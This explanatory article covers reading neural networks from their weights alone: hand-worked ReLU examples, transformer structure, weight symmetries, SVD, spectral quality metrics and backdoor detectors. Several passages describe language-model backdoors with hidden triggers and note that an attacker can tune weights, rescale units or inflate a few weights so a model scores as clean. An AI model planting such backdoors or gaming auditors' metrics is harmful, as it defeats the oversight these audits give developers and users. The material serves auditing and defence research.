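# Reading neural networks directly from their weights without running them

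## What the weights contain and what an auditor may use

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the function does something useful, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. The result is a file of numbers. Together with the architecture, which is the fixed set of operations that use these numbers, the file determines the network's output on every input.

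People usually study a trained network by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs. Reading the weights means studying the file that stores them, without running the network. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects this idea with the growth of public collections of trained models, which led researchers to treat weights as data, much like images or text.

*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) starts from the observation that a network's weights and architecture together fully specify what it does on all possible inputs. Nobody disputes this, but the behaviour can still be hard to work out from the weights, just as a large number fully specifies its prime factors without making them easy to find. The open question is how much of the behaviour anyone can recover with a practical amount of effort.

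### A network small enough to compute by hand

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and feed them through two hidden units to one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The function max(0, z), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights (all 1 here), adds up the products and a constant called its bias (0 for h₁ and −1 for h₂), and applies the ReLU to the sum. Biases count as weights too, so the file holds nine numbers: four incoming weights, two hidden biases, two outgoing weights and an output bias of 0.

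A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. With the input (1, 0), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. With (1, 1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 0. With (0, 0), h₁, h₂ and the output are all 0. The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. The intermediate values h₁ and h₂ are its activations, which change with the input while the nine weights stay the same.

Someone with only the file could have worked this out without running the network. The weights into h₁ make it count the inputs that are on. The bias of −1 makes h₂ count only those beyond the first, and its outgoing weight of −2 exactly cancels h₁'s count when both inputs are on.

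### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, which has more kinds of parts, but they are made from the same ingredients. The description here follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. That vector starts the residual stream, a running total at each position in the text. Every later layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. Layers affect each other through the stream, which does no processing itself.

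Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head has four matrices. To find how strongly the current position should draw on an earlier one, the head multiplies the current vector by the query matrix W_Q and the earlier vector by the key matrix W_K, then takes their dot product (multiply entry by entry and add up). The softmax function turns these scores into shares that sum to one. The value matrix W_V extracts what the head copies from the earlier position, and the output matrix W_O maps it into the residual stream at the current position. The scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K, and the copied content depends only on W_O W_V.

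Each attention layer is followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. An MLP is a larger version of the network computed by hand above, typically with four times as many hidden units as the residual stream has entries, though many models use a smoother function than the ReLU. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 attention layers, each with its own MLP. The unembedding matrix then turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's prediction for the next token.

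### Why anyone would read weights

Running a model shows only what it does on the inputs someone thought to try. Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors remark that creators and users keep discovering capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training. Capabilities can stay hidden without anyone intending it, though sometimes someone does intend it.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a model, and the trigger is the input pattern that sets it off. In the classic image example, the classifier labels ordinary photographs correctly but assigns any photograph containing a small white square, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose. In a language model, the trigger might be a string of characters that makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor because the model behaves normally when the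 trigger is absent.

Looking at activations instead of outputs gives an auditor only limited help in finding a planted trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the activations of a language model with such a trigger. The method cleanly separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones when the mix included 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it included 10. An auditor who does not know the trigger has no triggered prompts to add to the mix.

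A constructed example shows how much more reading the weights can reveal than testing. Take a ReLU unit with 40 inputs, each 0 or 1, with every weight equal to 1 and a bias of −39. If all 40 inputs are on, the sum is 40 − 39 = 1 and the unit fires. If any input is off, the sum is 0 or less and the unit outputs exactly 0. There are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion, so a million random tests have about a one in a million chance of finding the one that makes the unit fire. The output can't guide a search either, because an input with 39 ones gives the same 0 as an input with none. But the weights and bias are enough to work out the unit's behavior on all 1.1 trillion inputs, since the weighted inputs add up to at most 40 and any smaller total fails to exceed 39.

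The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of this problem, gives a similar example in *Competing with sampling*. A catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each true of one input in a million. Random sampling needs around 10¹⁸ runs to measure the probability. Someone who knows that there are three independent conditions can estimate the probability of each with about a million runs and multiply the results. Testing alone would not have revealed this structure.

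### Why real networks are harder

The 40-input unit is a deliberately easy example for someone reading the weights. Its inputs come directly from outside the network, so all 2⁴⁰ combinations can occur, and no later units process its output.

A unit deep inside a network takes the outputs of other units as its inputs, and its own weights don't show which combinations of those outputs are possible. If we added a unit to the hand-computed network that fires only when h₂ is on and h₁ is off, its weights would look reasonable, but it would never fire, because h₂ is on only when h₁ is on too. Finding this out requires examining the earlier layers, and a real model has dozens of them. Each ReLU in those layers either passes its input or blocks it, so 40 hidden units can have up to about a trillion on-off patterns. Deciding whether any input produces a given output is computationally hard in the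 worst case, a limit discussed further under what can be calculated for all inputs.

Researchers use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Ideally, each hidden unit would match one feature, but a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress several features into fewer dimensions and recover them. The networks stored five features in two dimensions when each feature was rarely present.

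Two hidden units can represent five features as arrows of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active, measuring along all five arrows gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for each of the two on the far side. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU sets the four false readings to zero and leaves 0.69 for the true one. The scheme fails when certain features are active together, so it works well only if that seldom happens. Because each hidden unit carries a mixture of features, no single weight has a meaning of its own.

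Large models appear to use superposition extensively. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found strong superposition in real language models. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of interpretable features that researchers have extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose activation vectors have far fewer entries.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate a network's average output over all inputs drawn from a bell curve without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. However, these networks had random weights, and training adds structure that the method's approximations leave out. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently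 than sampling* (2026), suggests that applying the method to trained networks will probably also require access to their training history. If so, the final weights determine a network's behaviour but don't contain all the information needed to estimate it efficiently.

### Two files, one function

Reading weights is also difficult because very different files can compute the same function. Here is the hand-computed network again, next to a rewritten version. The output bias is 0 in both.

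| File | Hidden unit | Incoming weights | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Original | 2 | 1, 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Rewritten | 1 | 4, 4 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Rewritten | 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

For the input (1, 1), unit 1 in the rewritten file gives 8 − 4 = 4, unit 2 gives 1, and the output is −2 + 2 = 0, as before. For (1, 0), the units give 0 and 0.5, and the output is 1. The two files give the same output for every possible input.

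Two changes produced the rewritten file, and both are weight symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function the same. The first, reordering, swapped the hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights. This leaves the function the same because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The second is rescaling. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and any bias by 4 makes its output four times as large, because max(0, 4z) = 4·max(0, z) for any z, and dividing the outgoing weight by 4 cancels the increase.

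*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues these symmetries and many more. Attention has an especially large group of them. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix leaves the attention scores unchanged if the key matrix absorbs the inverse, because the scores depend only on the product of the two matrices. Individual entries of W_Q therefore carry almost no information.

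A layer of 100 hidden units can be ordered in 100 factorial ways, about 10¹⁵⁸, and every ordering gives the same function. A program that learns to read weights from examples has to handle this redundancy, and Atkinson did so by training on hundreds of reshuffled copies of each network. Rescaling lets an attacker change any statistic that depends on the size of the weights without changing the function.

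### Splitting a matrix by strength

Many methods in later sections begin with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of pieces. Each piece responds to one input direction and produces one output direction. The SVD orders the pieces by their strengths, which are called singular values.

Take the matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). It sends the input (1, 1) to (3, 9) and the input (1, −1) to (3, −1). The two inputs are at right angles, and so are the two outputs, which is the property that singles these directions out. Along (1, 1) the matrix stretches lengths by √45, about 6.7. Along (1, −1) it stretches them by √5, about 2.2. Those are the singular values, and M splits accordingly:

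| Piece | Singular value | Rows of the piece |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to (1, 1), produces (1, 3) | 6.7 | (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5) |
| Responds to (1, −1), produces (3, −1) | 2.2 | (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) |

The two pieces sum to M. The stronger one accounts for 45/50, or 90%, of the sum of M's squared entries. In a matrix with thousands of rows, a person may have time to look at only a handful of strong pieces.

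Reordering hidden units does not change the singular values, because it only shuffles rows or columns, but rescaling the units does. The top singular value of the incoming weights is 2 in the original file above and about 5.7 in the rewritten file.

The SVD is most useful when an auditor can subtract one set of weights from another. Fine-tuning means training an existing model, the base model, a little further on new data. The weight difference is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, and its strongest pieces are candidates for whatever the extra training added. The LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a common form of fine-tuning that uses less compute, guarantees that the difference has few pieces. It freezes each large matrix, trains two thin ones, and adds their product to the frozen matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million,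 and its product has at most eight nonzero singular values.

### What "data-free" means

A data-free audit uses no real inputs, and in the strict form the auditor never runs the model. Researchers use the term more loosely. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines it in a footnote as having neither the model's training and test samples nor anything resembling them, though random noise is allowed. Since methods under the same label can have very different requirements, it helps to sort them into grades.

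| Grade | What the auditor uses besides the file | Does the suspect model run? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | The architecture | No |
| Weights plus base model | The model that the suspect one started from | No |
| Weights plus model zoo | A collection of trained networks with known properties | No |
| Random or synthetic inputs | Noise or generated examples | Yes, in whole or in part |
| Real traffic | Prompts or images from actual use | Yes |

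The detector from the footnote's paper, HTell, belongs to the grade of random inputs because it feeds random vectors into the last part of an image classifier and checks whether suspiciously many of them are assigned to one class. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a sister method, DFBScanner, which looks only at the weights of the final layer and never runs any part of the network. But its designers used 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose its statistics and thresholds, and the most accurate version has separate settings for each combination of architecture and dataset. Someone auditing an unfamiliar kind of model would first have to build such a collection, or zoo. A metanetwork, which takes another network's weights as input and predicts something about that network, belongs to the same grade as DFBScanner because it also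 learns from a zoo.

A method can also fall into more than one grade. Zhong and Raghunathan describe their method as data-free, and its first step needs only the two weight files to find the strongest directions of the weight difference. Its monitoring step, however, needs real traffic, because it compares those directions with activations from live prompts.

The "weights alone" grade describes only what the auditor hands over, and the reader of the weights may also use prior knowledge. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools and no way to run them. Ahmed found that the answers relied heavily on the language model's memory of famous public datasets.

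All five grades assume that the auditor has the weight file, but auditors of the leading commercial models often don't. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, which lets them send queries and see outputs but not inspect weights or activations. Weight reading is therefore mostly limited to developers, the few outsiders with white-box (full) access, and people studying models that anyone can download. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one such model, Llama-2 7B, on the sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2025.

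### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each model a suspicion score and flag the model if its score is above a threshold that the auditor picks. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the detector flags. The true positive rate is the share of bad models that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a random bad model scores above a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three bad models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. But to catch all three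 bad models, the auditor must set the threshold below 0.4, which also flags one of the three clean models.

The same thing happens in published results. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, fine-tuned a language model to answer questions about the weights of toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters each. On one type of backdoor it reached an AUROC of 0.93, but at the threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored models, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones. Among 50 models of each kind, that means 47 correct detections and 10 false alarms. When backdoored models are rare, false alarms make up a much larger share of the flagged models.

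Both measures also depend on which attacks the testers included. An adaptive attacker, who knows which detector the auditor will use, can hide a backdoor by adjusting the weights so that they score like a clean model's. A figure from a test without such attackers does not show that the detector would catch them.

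## Judging training quality from the spectrum of each weight matrix

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a way to check whether training worked, one layer at a time, using only the weight file. Their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization, holds that good training leaves a recognizable pattern in a weight matrix's singular values. WeightWatcher, an open-source program that Martin started in 2018, measures this pattern without using data or running the model.

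### What untrained weights look like

WeightWatcher takes a layer's weight matrix W, with N rows and M columns (N ≥ M), and computes WᵀW/N. The eigenvalues of this product are W's squared singular values divided by N, and their histogram is the layer's spectrum.

Training begins from random weights, whose spectrum is predictable. According to the Marchenko-Pastur law, if the entries of a large N by M matrix W (with N ≥ M) are independent with mean zero and variance σ², almost all the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N lie between σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))². For a 1,000 by 250 matrix with variance 1, that range is 0.25 to 2.25. An eigenvalue of 5 is well above this range, so it comes from training rather than from the random starting weights.

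Eigenvalues above the range show that a layer learned something, but not that it learned anything useful. In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and examined the 512 eigenvalues of its first layer. None were above the range before training, and 33 were afterwards. Loftus then trained the same network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. This time 389 eigenvalues were above the range, and the test accuracy was 9.9%, no better than guessing.

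### Fitting the tail

The theory therefore relies on the shape of the spectrum's upper end, its tail. In well-trained layers, the density of eigenvalues near a value λ often falls off roughly as λ^(−α), a power law. Doubling λ cuts the density to a quarter if α is 2, and to a sixty-fourth if α is 6. A small α means a heavy tail, in which very large eigenvalues are fairly common.

Better-trained networks tend to have weight matrices with heavier-tailed spectra. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, varied the batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update) in a small image classifier. As they cut the batch size from 500 to 2, the spectra of the fully connected layers went from random-looking to heavy-tailed, and accuracy rose.

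The standard estimate of the exponent is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ_min)

where λ_min is the point at which the tail starts and n is the number of eigenvalues from there up. Take a toy layer with eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the tail starts at 1, the logarithms are 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which add up to 4.16, and α is 1 + 4/4.16 = 1.96. Other starting points give very different answers:

| Tail starts at | Eigenvalues used | α |
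|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 8 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 4, 8 | 3.89 |

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, so the estimate of α is steadier, but it still depends on where the fit starts. WeightWatcher chooses the start that brings the fitted curve closest to the data. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) shows a layer of the image classifier VGG19 for which two starts fit almost equally well. When Loftus varied the cutoff between the top 30% and the top 5% of eigenvalues, the α of a typical trained network ranged from 1.47 to 1.87.

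Researchers also disagree on how to interpret α. Martin and Hinrichs treat 2 as ideal and anything from 2 to 6 as normal, with overfitted layers below that range and undertrained ones above it. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives 4 as the upper limit, so the two rules classify a layer with an α of 5 differently. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, fitted nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 published architectures and found 10–20% of the exponents below 2. Taken literally, the lower limit would classify all of those layers as overfitted.

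α can also change under weight symmetries, which leave the network's function the same. Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant doesn't change α, because λᵢ and λ_min scale by the same factor, but rescaling a single ReLU unit can. Suppose each eigenvalue of the toy layer belongs to one hidden unit, which happens when the units' incoming weight vectors are at right angles. Multiplying the last unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten raises its eigenvalue from 8 to 800 and lowers α from 1.96 to 1.46.

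### The test on published models

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) ran the largest early test in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2021. They collected hundreds of public models, without training any themselves or using any data, and checked whether measures computed from the weights could predict each model's published accuracy.

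Their main measure, weighted alpha (also called AlphaHat), multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the products over layers. They compared it with two ordinary measures of size, the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) and the spectral norm (the largest singular value). The table gives R², the share of the variation in test error that a straight-line fit explains, for four series of image classifiers.

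| Series | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

These numbers are high for every measure, and the plain spectral norm does best in two of the four series. The models within a series also differ mainly in depth, and deeper models are usually more accurate. Anyone can read the depth from the file, so a useful test would compare the measures with depth or parameter count, which the table omits.

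The wider survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Its summary covers 108 of more than 400 models and includes only architectures where the measures correlated positively with test error, so it can't show how often the measures fail. The journal version of *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* also reports average R² values of about 3.9, although R² cannot exceed 1.

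Among the language models in the study, OpenAI's original GPT and its successor GPT2-small have the same number of layers, but GPT2-small had more and better training data. Some layers of GPT had exponents as high as 12, while every layer of GPT2-small was at 6 or below, so plain α correctly distinguished the poorly trained model. Weighted alpha, for which lower is supposed to be better, ranked the two in the wrong order, with 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small. Martin and colleagues attribute this to abnormally small spectral norms in some of GPT's layers, which lowered its weighted score. Plain α did little to distinguish the larger GPT2 models, averaging 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81 from smallest to largest.

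Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, extended the testing to 51 published transformers from eight families and to hundreds more that they trained in different settings.

### Why the exponent might work

For years the exponent was an observed regularity that no one had derived. In 2025, Martin and Hinrichs published SETOL, a semi-empirical theory of learning that uses methods from statistical physics to try to derive it. The theory treats the trained layer as a fixed "teacher" and considers all the "student" matrices whose eigenvalues follow the same distribution. It defines the layer's quality as the average agreement between students and teacher, and the model's quality as the product over layers. The calculation assumes that layers contribute independently and that everything that helps on new data lies in the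 tail. With suitable approximations, Martin and Hinrichs recover both α and weighted alpha from it.

SETOL also adds a new condition for an ideally trained layer: the eigenvalues in the tail, suitably normalized, should multiply to 1, as 0.5, 1 and 2 do. In a three-layer network, Martin and Hinrichs found that this condition and α = 2 held at the same point in training, just before accuracy began to fall. They report that the two also coincide in many layers of large public models. This supports the mathematics, but both conditions are calculated from the same eigenvalues, so their agreement is not separate evidence that a large model is good.

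Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, use Bayesian statistics instead. They ask how probable the training labels are given the features that reach the final layer, averaged over possible final-layer weights. They show that if the network fits its training data exactly, the trained final layer alone determines this quantity, apart from terms that cancel when comparing models trained on the same data. When its one adjustable constant is set to the best value, their score is a fixed number plus half the logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. For eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, the arithmetic mean is 3.75, the geometric mean is 2.83, and the ratio is 1.33.

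Lower scores are better, and the lowest possible ratio is 1, when all the eigenvalues are equal, so a heavy tail doesn't improve the score taken on its own. But if the constant stays fixed during training, the theory gives an optimal heaviness, and a tail can be too heavy or too light. A ResNet50 image classifier had its lowest test error close to that optimum. But Wilson and colleagues had to use the training epoch with the lowest test error to set the constant, so the method cannot yet find that epoch without test data.

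Across finished models, their score had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy for image classifiers, −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. Neither language-model correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a magnitude of about 0.89 with only six models. The Pythia models also range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and the Qwen models from 2 to 397 billion, so parameter count is again the obvious alternative explanation.

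### Using the exponent during training

Developers can use α more easily than auditors can, because they compare layers within one model and have test data to check the result. Martin and Hinrichs cite earlier methods that use each layer's α to set its learning rate or the share of its weights to remove. *HTMuon* (2026) modifies Muon, an algorithm for updating weights, to produce heavier tails. It lowered α in most layers of LLaMA language models and ResNet classifiers and improved performance. The LLaMA models also had smaller norms, so the heavier tails may not have caused the improvement.

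*Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) adds weighted alpha to the training objective as a penalty, mostly early in training. Martin and Hinrichs advise against using α as an explicit penalty. They point out that the easiest way to get a heavy-tailed spectrum is to make a few individual weights very large, which is not how well-trained networks get theirs. Someone could also do this deliberately to make a bad model score well.

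SETOL's assumption that the tail holds everything useful is also in dispute. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), a random-matrix analysis of transformers, argues that the small singular values matter too. Compressing a language model by keeping only its large singular values may therefore discard useful information.

### Does it work within one architecture?

A 2020 public contest on predicting generalization provided a good test of this. The organizers supplied about 150 image classifiers in groups of fixed depth. Within each group, the models differed mainly in training settings, such as batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found that models with a lower average α tended to be more accurate in every group. The mean R² was 0.55 for the VGG-like models and 0.58 for the models from the other task.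 Ranking by α put about 70% of pairs of models in the right order in the VGG-like groups and about 80% in the others, compared with 50% for guessing.

When Martin and Mahoney pooled the second task's models across depths, the trend reversed, and higher α went with higher accuracy. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds inside every group flips when the groups are combined. They removed the reversal by using weighted alpha. But within the VGG-like groups, weighted alpha had a mean R² of only 0.09, and in the one group where it had a clear relationship with accuracy, the relationship had the wrong sign.

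Plain α is moderately informative about training settings when the architecture is fixed, while weighted alpha is better for comparing architectures of different sizes. An auditor therefore needs to know how the models differ before choosing a measure.

Loftus's experiments are less favourable. In 180 digit-recognition networks with clean labels and varying width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, α had an R² of 0.167 on held-out configurations. The overall size of the weights had a slightly higher R² of 0.219. Martin and Mahoney would predict part of this failure, since Loftus pooled networks of different depths, and accuracy varied only between 91.1% and 98.6%. But an auditor comparing unfamiliar models may well face the same mixture of depths.

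The exponent α did far better at detecting bad training data. Loftus trained one architecture with 21 levels of label noise, from none to completely random, and α in the middle layer predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.984, compared with 0.149 for the best norm. A detector built on this result also estimated the share of human labelling errors in a real image dataset, about 9%, to within 3 percentage points. But the detector needs calibration on networks trained with known amounts of noise, so it belongs in the model-zoo grade. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) found that a learned predictor can rank networks by accuracy very well if the zoo is large enough, as the section on training a second network to read weights explains.

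A more basic objection is that the tails may not follow power laws at all. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) applied standard statistical tests to layers of AlexNet and VGG19. The tests rejected a power law for many layers, and for others a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted better. Martin and Hinrichs reply that such failures are likely when researchers don't estimate α and the start of the tail together, though they accept that the cutoff version sometimes fits better. Even with a poor fit, α could still be useful as a measure of how steeply the tail falls, but the physical argument for treating 2 as a special value would be weaker.

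Wilson and colleagues found no correlation between their score and accuracy in vision transformers, or in classifiers that randomly switch off units just before the final layer during training. The measures based on α didn't correlate with accuracy in these models either.

### What an auditor can learn from a spectrum

Spectra are most dependable for finding layers that differ from the rest of their model. A layer has probably learned little if its spectrum is close to the Marchenko-Pastur prediction or its exponent is far above 6. Martin and Hinrichs found exponents between 2 and 6 in every layer of the language model Falcon-40B, whereas Llama-65B had many layers above 6 and a few below 2. They suspect that the layers below 2 were overloaded because those above 6 contributed too little. They produced a similar effect in a small network by restricting which layers could learn, but the explanation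 remains a hypothesis for Llama.

Another possible sign of overfitting is what Martin and Hinrichs call a correlation trap. To look for one, WeightWatcher shuffles a matrix's entries and computes the spectrum again. Shuffling destroys the correlations between entries, so the eigenvalues should fall back into the Marchenko-Pastur range. If one stays well above it, the cause is a few oversized weights or a shift in the average weight rather than a learned pattern.

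*Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) followed such traps in a small network over 10 million training steps. The network learned to generalize late and then lost the ability. Its first layer had no traps at 100,000 steps, one at a million steps (when test accuracy was highest), and an average of 7.5 after the collapse. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) also links the collapse to numerous traps. One trap alone proves little, since the network had one at peak accuracy, and Martin and Hinrichs don't claim that every trap does harm.

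Spectra can also reveal damage that is not apparent from accuracy figures. Martin, Peng and Mahoney examined a compressed version of the image classifier ResNet20 that had an accuracy of 91.02%, against 91.45% for the original. Compression had made the spectral norms of a few layers very different from those of the other layers. They could compare the compressed model with the original file, which makes such damage much easier to spot.

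None of this indicates which behaviour a network learned. Loftus's network with shuffled labels had an α of 3.5 in its first layer, within the normal range by either rule, although its accuracy was no better than chance. (Loftus used a fixed cutoff, so the figure may differ from WeightWatcher's.)

This limit applies to any measure that uses only singular values. Suppose a digit classifier is right 98% of the time, and its final weight matrix has one row for each digit. If every row moves down one place, along with its bias, and the last row moves to the top, the network calls a 3 a 4 and a 4 a 5, and it is right at most 2% of the time. Reordering rows doesn't change the singular values, so α, weighted alpha and the score of Wilson and colleagues stay the same. To find out what a layer does, an auditor also needs the directions that go with the singular values.

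## Recovering mechanisms by multiplying and splitting weight matrices

Singular values leave out a matrix's directions, which show where a layer's output goes next. If one layer computes Ax and the next multiplies the result by B, the matrix BA describes exactly what the two do together on every input, as long as there is no nonlinearity, such as a ReLU, between them. If there is one, an auditor has to approximate, or split the matrices into simpler parts and study those.

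### Which inputs interact

A modest thing to read from a network's weights is which of its inputs it combines. Two inputs interact if their joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. In x₁x₂ + x₃, the first two inputs interact and x₃ interacts with nothing. In a feedforward network, which has ordinary layers and no attention, inputs can interact only if they reach a common hidden unit, because signals that first meet in the final sum simply add up. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, turned this into a scoring rule called neural interaction detection. At each unit in the first hidden layer, the strength of the interaction between inputs i and j is

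strength = z × min(|wᵢ|, |wⱼ|)

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights from the two inputs into the unit, and z measures the unit's influence on the output. With one hidden layer, z is the size of the unit's outgoing weight. In deeper networks, the rule drops the minus signs from all the later weight matrices and multiplies them together, which gives an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit. Adding the strengths over all units gives the pair's score.

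Suppose a unit has incoming weights of 3, 2 and 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 2. Each pair of inputs is scored by multiplying the smaller of their incoming weights by the outgoing weight. The first two inputs score 2 × 2 = 4, and any pair that includes the third scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Using the average instead of the minimum would give the first and third inputs a score of 3.1, although the third barely affects the unit.

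Unlike the exponent α, this score doesn't change when someone rescales a ReLU unit. The two inputs of the hand-computed network score 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 in the original file and 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 in the rewritten one. But the score can count interactions that don't exist. In the original file, the sum going into h₁ is never negative when the inputs are 0 or 1, so its ReLU has no effect and h₁ just adds the inputs. All of the interaction comes from h₂, yet h₁ contributes a third of the score, because the rule doesn't take into account the biases or the range of the inputs.

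Tsang and colleagues trained networks on ten artificial functions of ten inputs each, whose interacting pairs they knew. The rule's average AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the best existing method, which fits tree models to the data and runs far more slowly. In a network trained on California house prices, the strongest pair was longitude and latitude. A version for larger groups sorts each unit's incoming weights and takes the top two inputs, the top three and so on as candidate groups. With ten inputs, this gives nine candidates per unit instead of 1,013 possible groups.

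They trained these networks with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, which an auditor with a finished file can't add. The rule also finds only the interactions the network learned, which may differ from those in the data. One test function contained √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), in which three inputs interact. Some of the networks had separate branches for single-input effects, and those branches learned to approximate the term with three independent curves. These networks made little use of the interaction, so the rule gave those inputs weak scores and its AUROC on that function fell to 0.70.

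### Where a head attends and what it writes

Attention suits matrix products better than MLPs do, because once the attention shares are fixed, the rest of a head's work is matrix multiplication. Take a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, and write tᵢ for the vector that is 1 in the place of token i and 0 everywhere else. With the embedding matrix W_E, the current token i becomes W_E tᵢ and an earlier token j becomes W_E tⱼ, so the dot product of query and key is

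attention score = tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) tⱼ

After the softmax, the head's effect on the prediction depends on its value and output matrices and the unembedding matrix W_U:

change in next-token scores = share × (W_U W_O W_V W_E) tⱼ

Elhage and colleagues call the first bracket the query-key (QK) circuit and the second the output-value (OV) circuit. Each is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table shows how strongly each current token attends to each earlier one, and the OV table shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Together with the direct path W_U W_E, these tables describe the whole one-layer model, apart from positions, biases and normalisation.

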